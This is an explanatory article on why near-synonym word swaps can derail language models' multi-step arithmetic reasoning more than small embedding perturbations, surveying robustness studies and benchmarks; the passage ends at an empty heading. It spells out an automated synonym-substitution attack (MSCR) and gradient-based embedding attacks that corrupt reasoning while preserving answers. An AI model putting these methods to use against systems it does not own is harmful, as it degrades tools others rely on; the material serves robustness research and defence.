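# Why swapping words can break a language model's multi-step reasoning when small changes to its embeddings may not

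## Two ways to disturb what a language model reads

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. People who build, test or defend such models sometimes deliberately change the input before the model answers, which is called a perturbation. They can replace words in the text, usually with near-synonyms, or slightly alter the numbers that represent the words inside the model. Both methods aim to preserve the meaning. On problems that take several steps, such as school arithmetic, replacing words may break the reasoning when slightly altering the numbers does not. No single paper makes this whole argument. Separate lines of work support its parts, and some of the links between the parts are inferences.

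### From text to reasoning steps

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Spelling, capital letters and spaces affect how text is divided, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it may become different tokens. Every token in the model's vocabulary has an index number, which the software uses from then on.

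The model uses the index to look up a row in a table. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write this table as a matrix *E* with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns, where *d* might be 768 or 1,024. Each row is a vector of *d* numbers, called the token's embedding. In their example, the words "thanks for all the" become the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model copies out those four rows. Training tends to place tokens that occur in similar contexts close together, so "sweet" is nearer to "honey" than to "soup".

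The embeddings, along with information about word order, then pass through the layers of a neural network. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines a token's vector with the vectors of the tokens before it, giving some more weight than others. At the end, the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software chooses one, adds its embedding to the end of the sequence and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) writes the distribution of the next token as *p*(*y*ᵏ⁺¹ | *x*, *y*¹, …, *y*ᵏ), where *x* is the prompt and *y*¹ to *y*ᵏ are the tokens written so far. Each new token therefore depends on the model's own earlier output as well as on the user's question.

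A model can use the loop to work through a problem before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the term "chain of thought" for "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" that leads to the answer. At first, users had to put worked examples in the prompt to get a model to produce these steps. Developers now train models to produce them by default, and some products hide them from the user.

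One small problem will serve as the example throughout:

> A shop sells pens in packs of 6. Ana buys 4 packs and gives away a third of the pens. How many pens remain?

The problem resembles those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems that take several arithmetic steps. In a correct chain of thought, 4 packs of 6 make 24 pens, a third of 24 is 8, and 24 − 8 leaves 16. Neither 24 nor 8 occurs in the question, so the model has to write them down and then read them back as input. The question also gives the operations in words rather than symbols. "Packs of 6" together with "4 packs" indicates multiplication, "a third of the pens" specifies both the fraction and the quantity it applies to, and "gives away" with "remain" indicates subtraction. A cue is a feature of the wording that the model uses to choose or carry out a step.

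### Replacing a word and moving a vector

Word substitution replaces a word in the input with another, usually a near-synonym, such as "bundles" for "packs". Inside the model, index *j* replaces index *i*, and row *E*ⱼ of the embedding table replaces row *E*ᵢ. *MSCR* (2025) describes an automated attack on mathematical reasoning that swaps single words. Because text is a sequence of discrete symbols, nobody can shift it by a tiny amount, so the attack gathers candidate words from three sources: nearby rows in the model's embedding table, WordNet (a dictionary that groups words by synonymy), and another model's predictions for the word when it is blanked out.

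These are three different ideas of what a near-synonym is. The word "sells" fits the gap in "Ana ___ 4 packs" as well as "buys" does, but it would change the problem. Researchers therefore need to check how well each swap preserves meaning, and any substitution experiment depends on the quality of its word list.

Even a perfect synonym changes the tokens a language model receives. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue of 68 text edits including typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, is organised around the idea that an edit can change the token sequence while a person reads the text as unchanged. Different edits change the tokens in different ways. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies misspellings, which tend to split a familiar word into rare fragments. A near-synonym usually just replaces one common word with another. Evidence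 about typing errors is therefore relevant to synonyms, but does not necessarily apply to them.

Embedding perturbation changes the vectors but leaves the text and its tokens as they are. An embedding *e* becomes *e* + δ, where δ is another list of *d* numbers, usually small ones. An early example, *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), trains text classifiers to withstand such changes. The method limits the length of δ. It also rescales the embeddings, because a model could otherwise learn embeddings so large that any δ of fixed length would be negligible by comparison. Whether δ is small therefore depends on the size of the embeddings.

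*PerturbScore* (2023) represents the two kinds of change as an altered text *S*′ and altered embeddings *X* + δ. If both words are single tokens, replacing *i* with *j* also amounts to adding δ = *E*ⱼ − *E*ᵢ at that position, where *E* is the embedding table. The swap produces exactly another row of the table, a vector that training has tied to a different word with its own typical contexts. A small δ instead moves the vector to a point between rows, where, as *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) points out, it typically no longer corresponds to any word.

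If embeddings had only two dimensions, "packs" might be at (2, 1) and "bundles" at (1, 2). Replacing "packs" with "bundles" would add (−1, 1), a move of length 1.41. An embedding perturbation might instead add (0.1, −0.1) to "packs", giving (2.1, 0.9). No word has that embedding, but it is 0.14 from "packs" and 1.56 from "bundles", so the original word is still easy to identify.

We can call a word recognisable if its disturbed vector is still closer to its original embedding than to any other. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) tests this by finding the vocabulary entry whose embedding points in the direction most similar to each disturbed vector, then checking whether that entry is the original token. If closeness is measured by plain distance instead, the vector is guaranteed to stay closest to its own row as long as δ is shorter than half the distance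 from that row to the nearest other row, which in the toy case means shorter than 0.71. The model doesn't do this lookup and computes directly with the shifted vector. Passing the test therefore shows that the word is recoverable, but not whether the layers above respond as they would have to the original.

### Why anyone disturbs an input on purpose

People most often disturb a model's input to test it. Standard benchmarks use clean text, while real users mistype, paste in odd spacing and phrase the same request in many ways. A tester who changes one such feature at a time can see whether a model's answers depend on it.

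Others disturb the input to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers design to make a model comply with harmful requests. A jailbreak's success often depends on its exact wording. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) run the model on several noisy copies of the prompt and choose each of the first tokens of the reply by a vote across the copies. Their method is related to randomised smoothing, in which a model answers many randomly disturbed copies of an input and the majority answer becomes the output. They add the noise to the embeddings because they hope this preserves more of the meaning than altering characters would.

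Privacy is another motive. Someone who sends a medical question to a company's server may want to hide the revealing parts by replacing words or transforming the embeddings before they leave the device.

Finally, a disturbance can help find where a model is unsure in a chain of thought. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*. They argue that a token's low probability is a poor guide to uncertainty, since a sentence may begin equally well with "At", "After" or "Now". Instead, they shift the embeddings of the preceding text slightly and measure how much each token's probability changes.

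Testers disturb a model's input to find failures. People who disturb it to defend the model or protect privacy need the disturbance to be effective while the model keeps reasoning about the user's problem. For them, the choice between changing words and changing embedding vectors matters in practice.

### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the argument has four premises:

1. Steps in a chain of thought depend on particular words in the input.
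2. A near-synonym may not do the same work as the word it replaces.
3. When a step goes wrong for this reason, the loss carries into later steps.
4. A small change to an embedding leaves the word recognisable.

The conclusion is that an embedding perturbation may spare reasoning that a word substitution breaks.

The pens problem illustrates how a word swap might do this. "Gives away" and "shares" are interchangeable in many sentences, but Ana can share a third of her pens with a colleague and still have all of them on her desk. Replacing "gives away" with "shares" therefore weakens the cue for subtraction, and an answer of 24 is no longer absurd. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that the damage from misspelt words depends on whether the rest of the prompt can supply the lost information. In the pens problem, only the word "remain" still points to subtraction.

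The premise about later steps is based on the loop described above, in which every new token depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose the model had written 30 by mistake for the number of pens Ana buys. It would then take a third of 30, which is 10, and subtract that from 30 to get 20. The answer would be wrong even though the arithmetic in both later steps is correct.

Adding a small δ to the embeddings of "gives away" leaves vectors that are still closest to "gives" and "away". If the original vectors carry the cue, the shifted ones should too. Wen and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they treat a slightly disturbed text as a valid neighbour of the original. But inferring that the cue still works because the words are recognisable requires assuming that a small shift in a vector changes the network's response only slightly.

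Swapping words does not always break a model's reasoning. Many substitutions, such as "packets" for "packs", leave every step of the pens problem in place. Even a substitution that makes a step wrong may not change the final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which alters steps in the middle of a chain of thought, distinguishes three continuations. The model can carry the error forward, identify and correct it, or proceed as if the altered step had never been there. If 24 were replaced with 30, for example, a model might go back to "4 packs" and "packs of 6" and still reach 16.

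The effect of changing the embeddings depends on the size and direction of δ. Enough noise moves the embedding of "packs" closer to another word's embedding than to its original position, and the premise that words stay recognisable then fails. A small δ can also do harm if someone chooses its direction carefully.

### Random and worst-case changes

A random perturbation is chosen by chance, without regard to its effect on the model. For embeddings, researchers usually add Gaussian noise, which shifts each number in each vector by an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For words, they can pick a replacement at random from a list of synonyms.

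A worst-case perturbation is the outcome of a search for a change that makes the model fail. With embeddings the search can use the gradient, which records how a given measure of the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each input number. Wen and colleagues define a one-step version alongside their random one. Let *F*(*H*) be the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the model's response, given the embeddings *H*. The disturbed embeddings are then

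*Ĥ* = *H* − α · sgn(∇*F*(*H*)),

so every number moves by the same small amount α, up or down, in whichever direction makes the response less probable. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) repeats gradient steps and, after each of them, clips the embeddings back to within a distance ε of where they started. Its search has an unusual target, a change that leaves the tokens and the final answer the same and makes the reasoning wrong. A test that looks only at final answers would miss such a change.

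An attacker can look for word swaps by trial and error, even though there is no gradient to follow directly from one synonym to the next. The *MSCR* attack substitutes one candidate after another until the model gives a wrong answer.

| | Chance decides | A search decides |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | a synonym picked by lot | candidates tried until the model fails, as in *MSCR* |
| Embedding perturbation | Gaussian noise, as in one version of the defence by Hase and colleagues | gradient steps within a size limit, as in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* |

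A fair comparison of word swaps with embedding changes sets random changes against random ones, or searched-for changes against searched-for ones. It is easy to mix the two kinds by accident, because many papers on word substitution study attacks, while many on embedding noise study defences. The resulting error can be large. If each of 20 candidate synonyms independently has a 5% chance of upsetting the model, a random swap does harm 5% of the time, but a search through all 20 finds a harmful swap with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Comparing that 64% with the effect of Gaussian noise would wrongly attribute the effect of searching to the use of words.

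Even within a column, one swapped word and a noise level of σ = 0.1 can't be compared directly, because they have no common unit. An experimenter can disturb the same share of tokens with both methods, or tune both to give the same protection against an attacker or an eavesdropper and then measure which one harms reasoning more. The second comparison is more informative for a defence or a privacy tool, because people use these tools for protection.

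## How much accuracy a changed word costs

Published estimates of how much rewording problems lowers a model's accuracy on GSM8K range from about 1 percentage point to almost 50. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, but much of it depends on whether the experimenters searched for wording that lowered accuracy or used ordinary wording.

### Random synonyms

In *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, Zheng and Saparov (2023) replaced nouns and verbs at random with WordNet synonyms, giving each word a 0.2 probability of replacement. In separate tests, they swapped neighbouring letters, repeated a sentence, or inserted the result of the first reasoning step into the question. They set the rates so that the synonym and letter-swap tests changed a similar number of tokens. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small versions of Llama 2, all run at temperature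 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable next token.

Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most. On GSM8K, it lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 9.7 to 12.2 points, depending on how the prompt asked for the reasoning. Typing errors lowered it by 3.4 to 4.4 points, and a repeated sentence by 4.6 to 6.2. Zheng and Saparov suspect that rare phrasing caused the larger drop, because the program replaced each word without regard to the words around it and produced sentences such as "She eats three repasts per day".

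Their second experiment partly supports this explanation. They put eight worked examples before each test question and disturbed none, one, two, four or all eight of them in the same way as the question. Typing errors aside, disturbing all eight examples instead of none raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 3.5 points, with gains between 1.1 and 11.4. Disturbed examples can't restore a fact that a swap has removed from the test question, so part of the original loss probably came from unfamiliar wording, which a model can adjust to.

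Another part of the drop in accuracy may have come from swaps that changed a question's answer. In Zheng and Saparov's example, Elsa has 5 cars and Anna has 2 more cars than Elsa. After the swaps, Anna has 2 more "vehicles" than Elsa, and the question is how many "automobiles" they have together. Most readers will guess that both words still mean cars, but read literally, the answer is no longer 12 if Elsa also owns a motorcycle or Anna owns a van. Zheng and Saparov acknowledge that some of their disturbances could have side effects and might need to be checked by hand.

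### Searching for a word that fails

*MSCR*, which Zhishen Sun, Guang Dai and Haishan Ye published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, searches for a single-word change that makes the model fail. The program goes through the question word by word:

1. It collects candidates from its three sources: ten from the embedding table, up to five from WordNet, and every word to which the blank-filling model, BERT, gives a probability above 0.1.
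2. It filters the candidates from the embedding table. Control characters, non-Latin characters and bare punctuation go, while variants that contain the word's stem or differ slightly in spelling stay.
3. It substitutes one candidate. A candidate from the embedding table replaces the word in one place, and a candidate from WordNet or BERT replaces it throughout the question.
4. It puts the altered question to the model. If the answer matches the original solution, the program moves on to the next candidate and then to the next word.
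5. At the first answer that doesn't match, a second model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, judges whether the answer is wrong for the altered question. If it is, the attack has succeeded.

The researchers attacked twelve open models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems. They then tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o on the altered questions they had found for one of these models, Gemma 3 27B, without searching for new ones.

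| Model | Points lost on GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy | Answer length on GSM8K | Points lost on MATH500 | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 18.80 | 94.39% → 75.59% | × 1.78 | 13.80 | 93.00% → 79.20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.31 | 98.10% → 77.79% | × 1.91 | 17.00 | 92.00% → 75.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.68 | 90.75% → 53.07% | × 1.09 | 35.40 | 47.00% → 11.60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 39.28 | 94.09% → 54.81% | × 1.08 | 21.60 | 83.20% → 61.60% |
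| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 49.89 | 85.90% → 36.01% | × 1.08 | 26.40 | 76.20% → 49.80% |
| o3 (transferred questions) | 15.88 | 97.41% → 81.53% | – | 6.80 | 98.20% → 91.40% |
| GPT-4o (transferred questions) | 17.21 | 96.28% → 79.07% | – | 7.80 | 76.00% → 68.20% |

Answers also grew longer. The largest average increase was for Gemma 3 4B, from 412 tokens to 882 on GSM8K, and a few answers from reasoning models grew more than tenfold. Answers from the older Gemma 2 models hardly changed in length. *MSCR* speculates that weaker models match keywords to a stock solution and so do no extra reasoning when the wording changes. The search could also account for some of the growth, because it stops at a wrong answer. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones even on unaltered questions, collecting wrong answers will raise the average length regardless of how the wording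 affects it.

### What repeated tries do to the score

The models in *MSCR* ran at temperature 0.6, so the same model can solve a question on one try and miss it on the next. Accuracy before the attack is based on a single try. Accuracy after the attack counts a question as solved only if the model has no confirmed failure on any candidate.

This difference alone can produce a large drop. The pens problem has 24 words, counting the numbers, so with five candidates per word, the program could test the model on 120 versions of it. Suppose that the swaps have no effect and the model solves the problem 99.9% of the time. The chance of at least one failure in 120 independent tries is still 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%. If the model solves the problem 99% of the time, the chance is 70%. Repeating the whole procedure doesn't remove this effect, because each run gives the model just as many chances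 to fail. *MSCR* reports averages over three complete runs, and the standard deviation of 0.04 points in Gemma 3 27B's drop on GSM8K shows only that the procedure gives a stable result.

Real errors are less independent than this calculation assumes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on simple tasks that most people can do. It grouped prompts into families of four close variants and counted a family as solved only if the model answered all four correctly on four tries each. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but solved only 85.8% of the families on average. If errors were independent, a 3% error rate would have left about 61% of families solved, so the errors must cluster on particular prompts. Even so, requiring 16 correct answers lowered the score by more than ten points, with no attacker choosing the wording. The test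 includes only prompts that at least one earlier model failed, and more than half of them contain an image, so we can't assume the gap would be the same size on GSM8K.

A baseline would separate the effect of the changed words from the effect of repeated attempts. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on how to interpret experiments that edit prompts, proposes comparing the edit of interest with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. It also measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. For a search like the one in *MSCR*, the matching baseline would be to ask the original question as many times as the attack asks altered ones. A second control would test one randomly chosen candidate for each question, with no search. *MSCR* reports neither, so its figures don't show how often a typical candidate does harm.

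Another safeguard is to compare accuracies rather than single answers. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tests problems that a model solved every time in their original wording. It classes the model's success on a problem as spurious only if accuracy falls by at least 25 percentage points under one of seven kinds of rewriting, which include rephrasing, renaming and typing errors, so one unlucky answer among many doesn't count as a break. The label still depends on the rewriting that lowers accuracy most, and because accuracy starts at 100%, chance can only lower it.

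### Rewording without a search

Accuracy falls much less when the new wording isn't chosen by a search, at least for recent models. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave paraphrased GSM8K problems to fourteen configurations of then-current models, up to GPT-5.1, and ran every problem at least five times. Accuracy fell by 1.17 points on average. Results ranged from a loss of 2.51 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a gain of 1.04 for Grok 3. The o3 model, which lost 15.88 points on the transferred *MSCR* questions, lost 0.19 on ordinary paraphrases.

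Rewording can also help a model. One GSM8K problem is about a man's earnings in April, including a weekly bonus, but doesn't specify whether to count April as four weeks. A version that states the four weeks is easier to answer correctly. Such gains offset losses in the net change in accuracy, so studies that count only the answers that turn from right to wrong will report larger effects for the same behaviour. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts this way for changed names and number formats.

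Singh and colleagues found larger drops in accuracy when they rewrote the story but kept the calculation, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.02 points on these versions, and by 13.53 points on versions made from problems that another benchmark had already altered. These rewrites change much more than a few words, and the sample isn't random, because a filter discarded many of the versions on which three other models agreed, which made the remaining set harder.

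Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, paraphrased 100 school arithmetic problems at five levels, from light edits to thorough rewriting, measured by the share of the character sequence that had changed. Every paraphrase had to keep the original numbers and pass two model-based checks that its meaning was unchanged. The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled paraphrase well, but all four failed when given added instructions that contradicted the task. Golsefid's main marker of failure is coarse. A model "collapses" at the first level where its accuracy is below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems, so one that starts at 95% could lose 18 points without reaching that threshold.

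Tests on harder problems have very small samples. *Magenta* (2026), which combines a language model with the proof-checking language Lean, includes a test on the 2026 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. One model paraphrased the problems and another checked the paraphrases. K2-Horizon-375B's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of the 7B model in the same family fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the larger model lost one problem and the smaller lost three. With the Lean-based system added, both models solved every problem in both wordings.

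All these experiments test paraphrase, which changes sentence structure as well as words. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) comes closer to testing word substitution. It applies five kinds of change to problems from GSM8K, the harder MATH collection and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several documents. A full paraphrase and a synonym swap, which replaces two or three common verbs or adjectives, affect the words that carry the content. The other three changes affect the presentation by reordering sentences, changing the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence.

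For each combination *c* of model, benchmark and prompting method, and each kind of change *o*, they computed

IR(*c*, *o*) = the share of questions on which the model's answer differs from its own answer to the original question.

The gap is the average of this share over the two content changes minus its average over the three presentation changes. Ordinary variation between runs should raise both averages, so the subtraction helps cancel it. Zhang and Guo also matched the two groups for the amount of text they changed. Across 68 combinations covering ten models, the gap averaged 19.69 points and was positive in 64.

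This looks like strong evidence that the words matter more than the layout, but it doesn't measure the cost of a synonym. An answer that changes from wrong to right raises the score as much as one that changes from right to wrong, and the average merges synonyms with full paraphrases. The result is also less stable than the headline figure suggests:

- A small Qwen model wrote the synonyms and paraphrases, and a larger one checked them. Without the Qwen models among those tested, the gap shrinks to 11.10 points.
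- On a model that Zhang and Guo held back until they had fixed their analysis, Qwen2.5-14B, the gap was 1.08 points in the cases where they expected it to appear.
- When a second model rejudged 1,486 decisions, its agreement with the first was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). By its verdicts the gap was positive in 20 of 36 combinations.
- In the 28 combinations that served as the comparison for the held-back model, the gap was positive in just 14. That is hard to reconcile with 64 out of 68 in the full set, unless the two counts rest on different runs or measures.

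The direction of the effect seems credible for the models in the main set, but the effect could be close to zero on a new model.

Few of these results concern the models people now use. The newest model tested is Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kelly and colleagues included in November 2026 with 17 others, most of them released since late July. Their variants rename things, reorder clauses and change the layout, so their findings are more about consistency than synonyms. The most recent evidence on paraphrase is the test of K2-Horizon-375B, in which the model lost one problem. Changing names and numbers had a similarly small effect on a slightly older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 1.3 points in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). Rewording may well reduce average accuracy only slightly in current models too, but the experiments with random synonyms and the search-based attacks used only earlier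 models.

### Whether the question stays the same

When a model's answer to an altered question doesn't match the original answer, that shows weak reasoning only if the original answer still applies. It applies in some of the examples printed in *MSCR* but not in others. In one example, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The house is then worth $200,000 and the profit is $70,000. The attack changed "by 150%" to "to 150%", so the house is now worth $120,000 and the man has lost $10,000. Gemma 3 27B answered $65,000, which is wrong on either reading. But a model that gave the correct new answer would also have failed the first comparison with the old solution, and would have been marked wrong unless the second model accepted its answer.

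Other examples leave the meaning unchanged. The attack turned "Carla" into "carla" and "What is" into "What Is". In the house problem, it replaced "Josh" with "he", and Gemma 2 27B then calculated 150% as 0.150, a mistake with no visible connection to the pronoun. In another problem, "less than" became "less Ethan". Qwen2.5-Math-7B still restated the task correctly as finding the greatest integer less than a certain number. It went wrong much later, when it took 6768 + 1144√35 (about 13,536) to be slightly less than 6769. Failures like these fit the explanation from repeated tries at least as well as the idea that a cue was lost.

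The transferred questions help distinguish the explanations. If Gemma 3 27B fails a question by chance, that is no reason to expect o3 to fail it too. Yet on GSM8K, o3 lost 15.88 points of accuracy, which is 78% of Gemma's 20.31-point loss, and GPT-4o lost 85% as much as Gemma. On MATH500, the figures were 40% for o3 and 46% for GPT-4o. If the test set kept the original wording wherever the attack on Gemma had failed, the two OpenAI models also failed most of the GSM8K questions that the attack made Gemma fail.

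Chance alone can't explain so much overlap. Either the three models share a weakness for certain wordings, or the word swaps changed many of the questions so that the original answer was no longer correct. The second explanation should be taken seriously, because o3 loses almost nothing on ordinary paraphrases and because a model that reasons correctly is still marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. It would also account for the lower overlap on MATH500 if more of the content there is in formulas, which a one-word swap leaves intact. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. Someone would have to read the questions that o3 missed, and *MSCR* reports no human check that its altered questions are equivalent to the originals.

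The program needs such a check because its sources can supply words that change a question's meaning. It collects WordNet synonyms from every sense of a word, and for "pen" these include "penitentiary". BERT's suggestions only have to fit the gap, so the program can replace one preposition with another that means something different. The method's description refers to "synonyms or antonyms" as candidates. A high similarity score for the whole question does little to rule out a change in meaning, since "by 150%" and "to 150%" differ by a single short word.

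Researchers met the same problem in earlier attacks on text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that people may call two sentences "similar" because few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. It recommends asking people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the change preserves the meaning, and accepting only changes that average at least 4. When *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) put such a question to paid online workers, they tended to disagree that the replacements preserved the meaning. This held for every attack in the study, with or without the surrounding text. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore estimates a "real" success rate, which counts an attack only if human readers accept the new text as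 equivalent. Applying the same correction to *MSCR* would show how much of its accuracy drop is due to the models.

In arithmetic problems, a word swap can preserve the answer without preserving the meaning, or the reverse. If Ana "sells" a third of her pens instead of giving them away, the answer is still 16, though "sells" and "gives away" aren't synonyms. If the shop sells pens in "packs" of 6 and Ana buys 4 "boxes", the two words are fair substitutes, but the reader no longer knows how many pens a box holds. A program can easily create the second problem by replacing a word in only one of the places where it occurs. Zhang and Guo use a judge that accepts a rewritten question if correct solutions to both versions give the same answer. Such a judge has to solve the problem itself, and a small model will sometimes get it wrong.

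Human review is more reliable, but laborious. When Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of simple prompts, they discarded 115 because of ambiguous wording, unfaithful variants, wrong reference answers or problems with the automatic grading. Singh and colleagues had two people review each of their story-changing versions, but an example in their error analysis is still questionable. In the easier version, Arjun goes to a shop with $1,100 and spends all but $11. He buys four packets of crackers at 25 cents each and spends the rest on pretzels at a dollar each, which makes 1,088 pretzels. In the harder version, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets at the same prices, "ending up with 1% of her money as change". The intended answer is again 1,088. But if she spent $1,100, she bought 1,099 of the dollar baskets, and a model that gives that answer has read the question correctly.

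## What a near-synonym can take away

Replacing "shop" with "store" is harmless in the pens problem because no step of the solution uses the word. A reader who skipped it would still reach 16. Other near-synonyms are riskier because they replace words the solution depends on.

### Reference, quantity and operation

Suppose a program changes "packs" to "bundles", but only at the second mention:

> A shop sells pens in packs of 6. Ana buys 4 bundles and gives away a third of the pens. How many pens remain?

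The text no longer states how many pens Ana buys, just as when "boxes" replaced "packs" above. Most readers will assume that a bundle holds 6, since the shop sells pens no other way. The repeated word was a cue that the two phrases refer to the same thing. If the program changes both mentions, the cue remains, because "4 bundles" matches "bundles of 6".

Changing "a third" to "a part" does more damage. Ana still buys 24 pens, but she could have given away any number from 1 to 23, so the problem has no single answer. "A third" was the only cue to that quantity. Few people would pick "part" as a synonym for "third", but a program that checks only whether a word fits the sentence could. A model that still answers 16 has either guessed the fraction or memorised the original problem, yet it gets the mark, while a model that correctly replies that information is missing does not.

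Words that indicate which operation to use are harder to list. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) uses a list of 109 words that signal arithmetic, including 28 for subtraction (such as "remain", "left" and "spent") and 9 for multiplication (such as "per", "each" and "twice"). In the pens problem, "remain" is on the subtraction list but "gives away" isn't, and nothing on the multiplication list matches "packs of 6". A substitution program that protected the listed words could therefore still replace "gives away" with "shares".

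Word problems often repeat these cues. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) uses pairs of templates that need different operations. In one template, a person collects *x* stamps, buys *y* more and "inherits" *z*, so the total is *x* + *y* + *z*. In its counterpart, the person "loses" *z*, so the answer is *x* + *y* − *z*. The closing question also changes, from "Total stamps?" to "How many left?", so a reader who misses the verb can still get the operation from the question. In the pens problem, "remain" likewise signals subtraction if the reader misses "gives away", but no other wording supplies the fraction if the reader misses "a third".

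### Familiar phrasing

A swap that preserves reference, quantity and operation can still reduce accuracy if the new wording is less familiar. Training data contains many problems that end with "How many are left?", and a model may have learned to start a stock procedure after such a phrase. School pupils do something similar. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from the viewpoint of mathematics education, describes pupils who skip picturing the situation. This shortcut often works on standard problems, which need only a simple calculation with the given numbers.

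Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, measured what rare wording costs. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite GSM8K questions ten times in common words and ten times in rare ones. For a text *x* with *K* words, they estimated its frequency as the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words:

freq(*x*) = (freq(*x*₁) · freq(*x*₂) · … · freq(*x*ₖ))^(1/*K*)

They kept the rewritings with the highest and lowest frequency, and three annotators compared both with the original. They used only the 738 pairs where all three annotators were sure that the meaning was the same. Rare wording lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 71.54% to 63.55%, GPT-4o-mini's from 68.70% to 60.70%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 88.75% to 80.49%. When a model solved a question in the rare wording, it also solved it in the common wording, so no gains offset the losses.

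These losses of about 8 points are much larger than the average loss of 1.17 points that Singh and colleagues found for ordinary paraphrases. The difference may arise partly because Lu and colleagues picked the rarest of twenty rewritings and tested older models. The models' GSM8K scores were low even with the common wording, which suggests that something else in the set-up lowered accuracy. Lu and colleagues rewrote whole sentences, so a single rare word probably causes a smaller loss.

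The best-known test of single familiar words is from 2024, and its models are now several generations old. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, define token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when someone changes tokens without changing the logic. In one of their tests, they turned the horses of a classic racing puzzle into bunnies. In another, they replaced "all" and "some" in 200 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One of these runs:

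> All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly.

This reasoning is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly may not include any roses. The altered version begins with "Roses are flowers" and has "a subset of" in place of "some". If the wording makes no difference, a model should get about as many pairs right only in the original version (*n*₁₂) as only in the altered one (*n*₂₁). Jiang and colleagues tested this with the statistic

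*z* = (*n*₂₁ − *n*₁₂) / √(*n*₂₁ + *n*₁₂).

For GPT-4-turbo, *n*₁₂ was 60 and *n*₂₁ was 3, which gives *z* = −57/√63 = −7.18, far beyond what chance would produce. Other models behaved very differently. These are the results when the prompt asked the model to think step by step but gave no worked examples:

| Model | Only the original right | Only the altered version right | Net change in accuracy |
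|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 60 | 3 | −28.5 points |
| Mistral Large | 47 | 0 | −23.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43 | 7 | −18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 4 | −14.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20 | 3 | −8.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 4 | −1.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 | 20 | +9.5 |

Only 23 of the 54 combinations of model and prompting method show a statistically significant loss, although Jiang and colleagues write that models fail "in most instances". Claude 3 Sonnet's gain doesn't count as an effect because the test was for losses only. Three worked examples with reasoning steps reduced GPT-4-turbo's figures to 14 against 3 and GPT-4o's to 12 against 4.

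The design also doesn't show how the models reached their answers. All 200 syllogisms have the same invalid form, so the right answer is always "No". A model could score 100% by recognising the pattern "All … Some … Therefore some" as a textbook fallacy. It could also lose accuracy because the new wording made it more likely to say "Yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) addresses this by measuring a model's general leaning towards one answer separately from its other errors. The synonyms are also imperfect. In mathematics, the empty set is a subset of every set, so "a subset of roses fade quickly" is true even if no rose does, and under that strict reading the altered argument is valid.

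### Pattern matching or a lost cue

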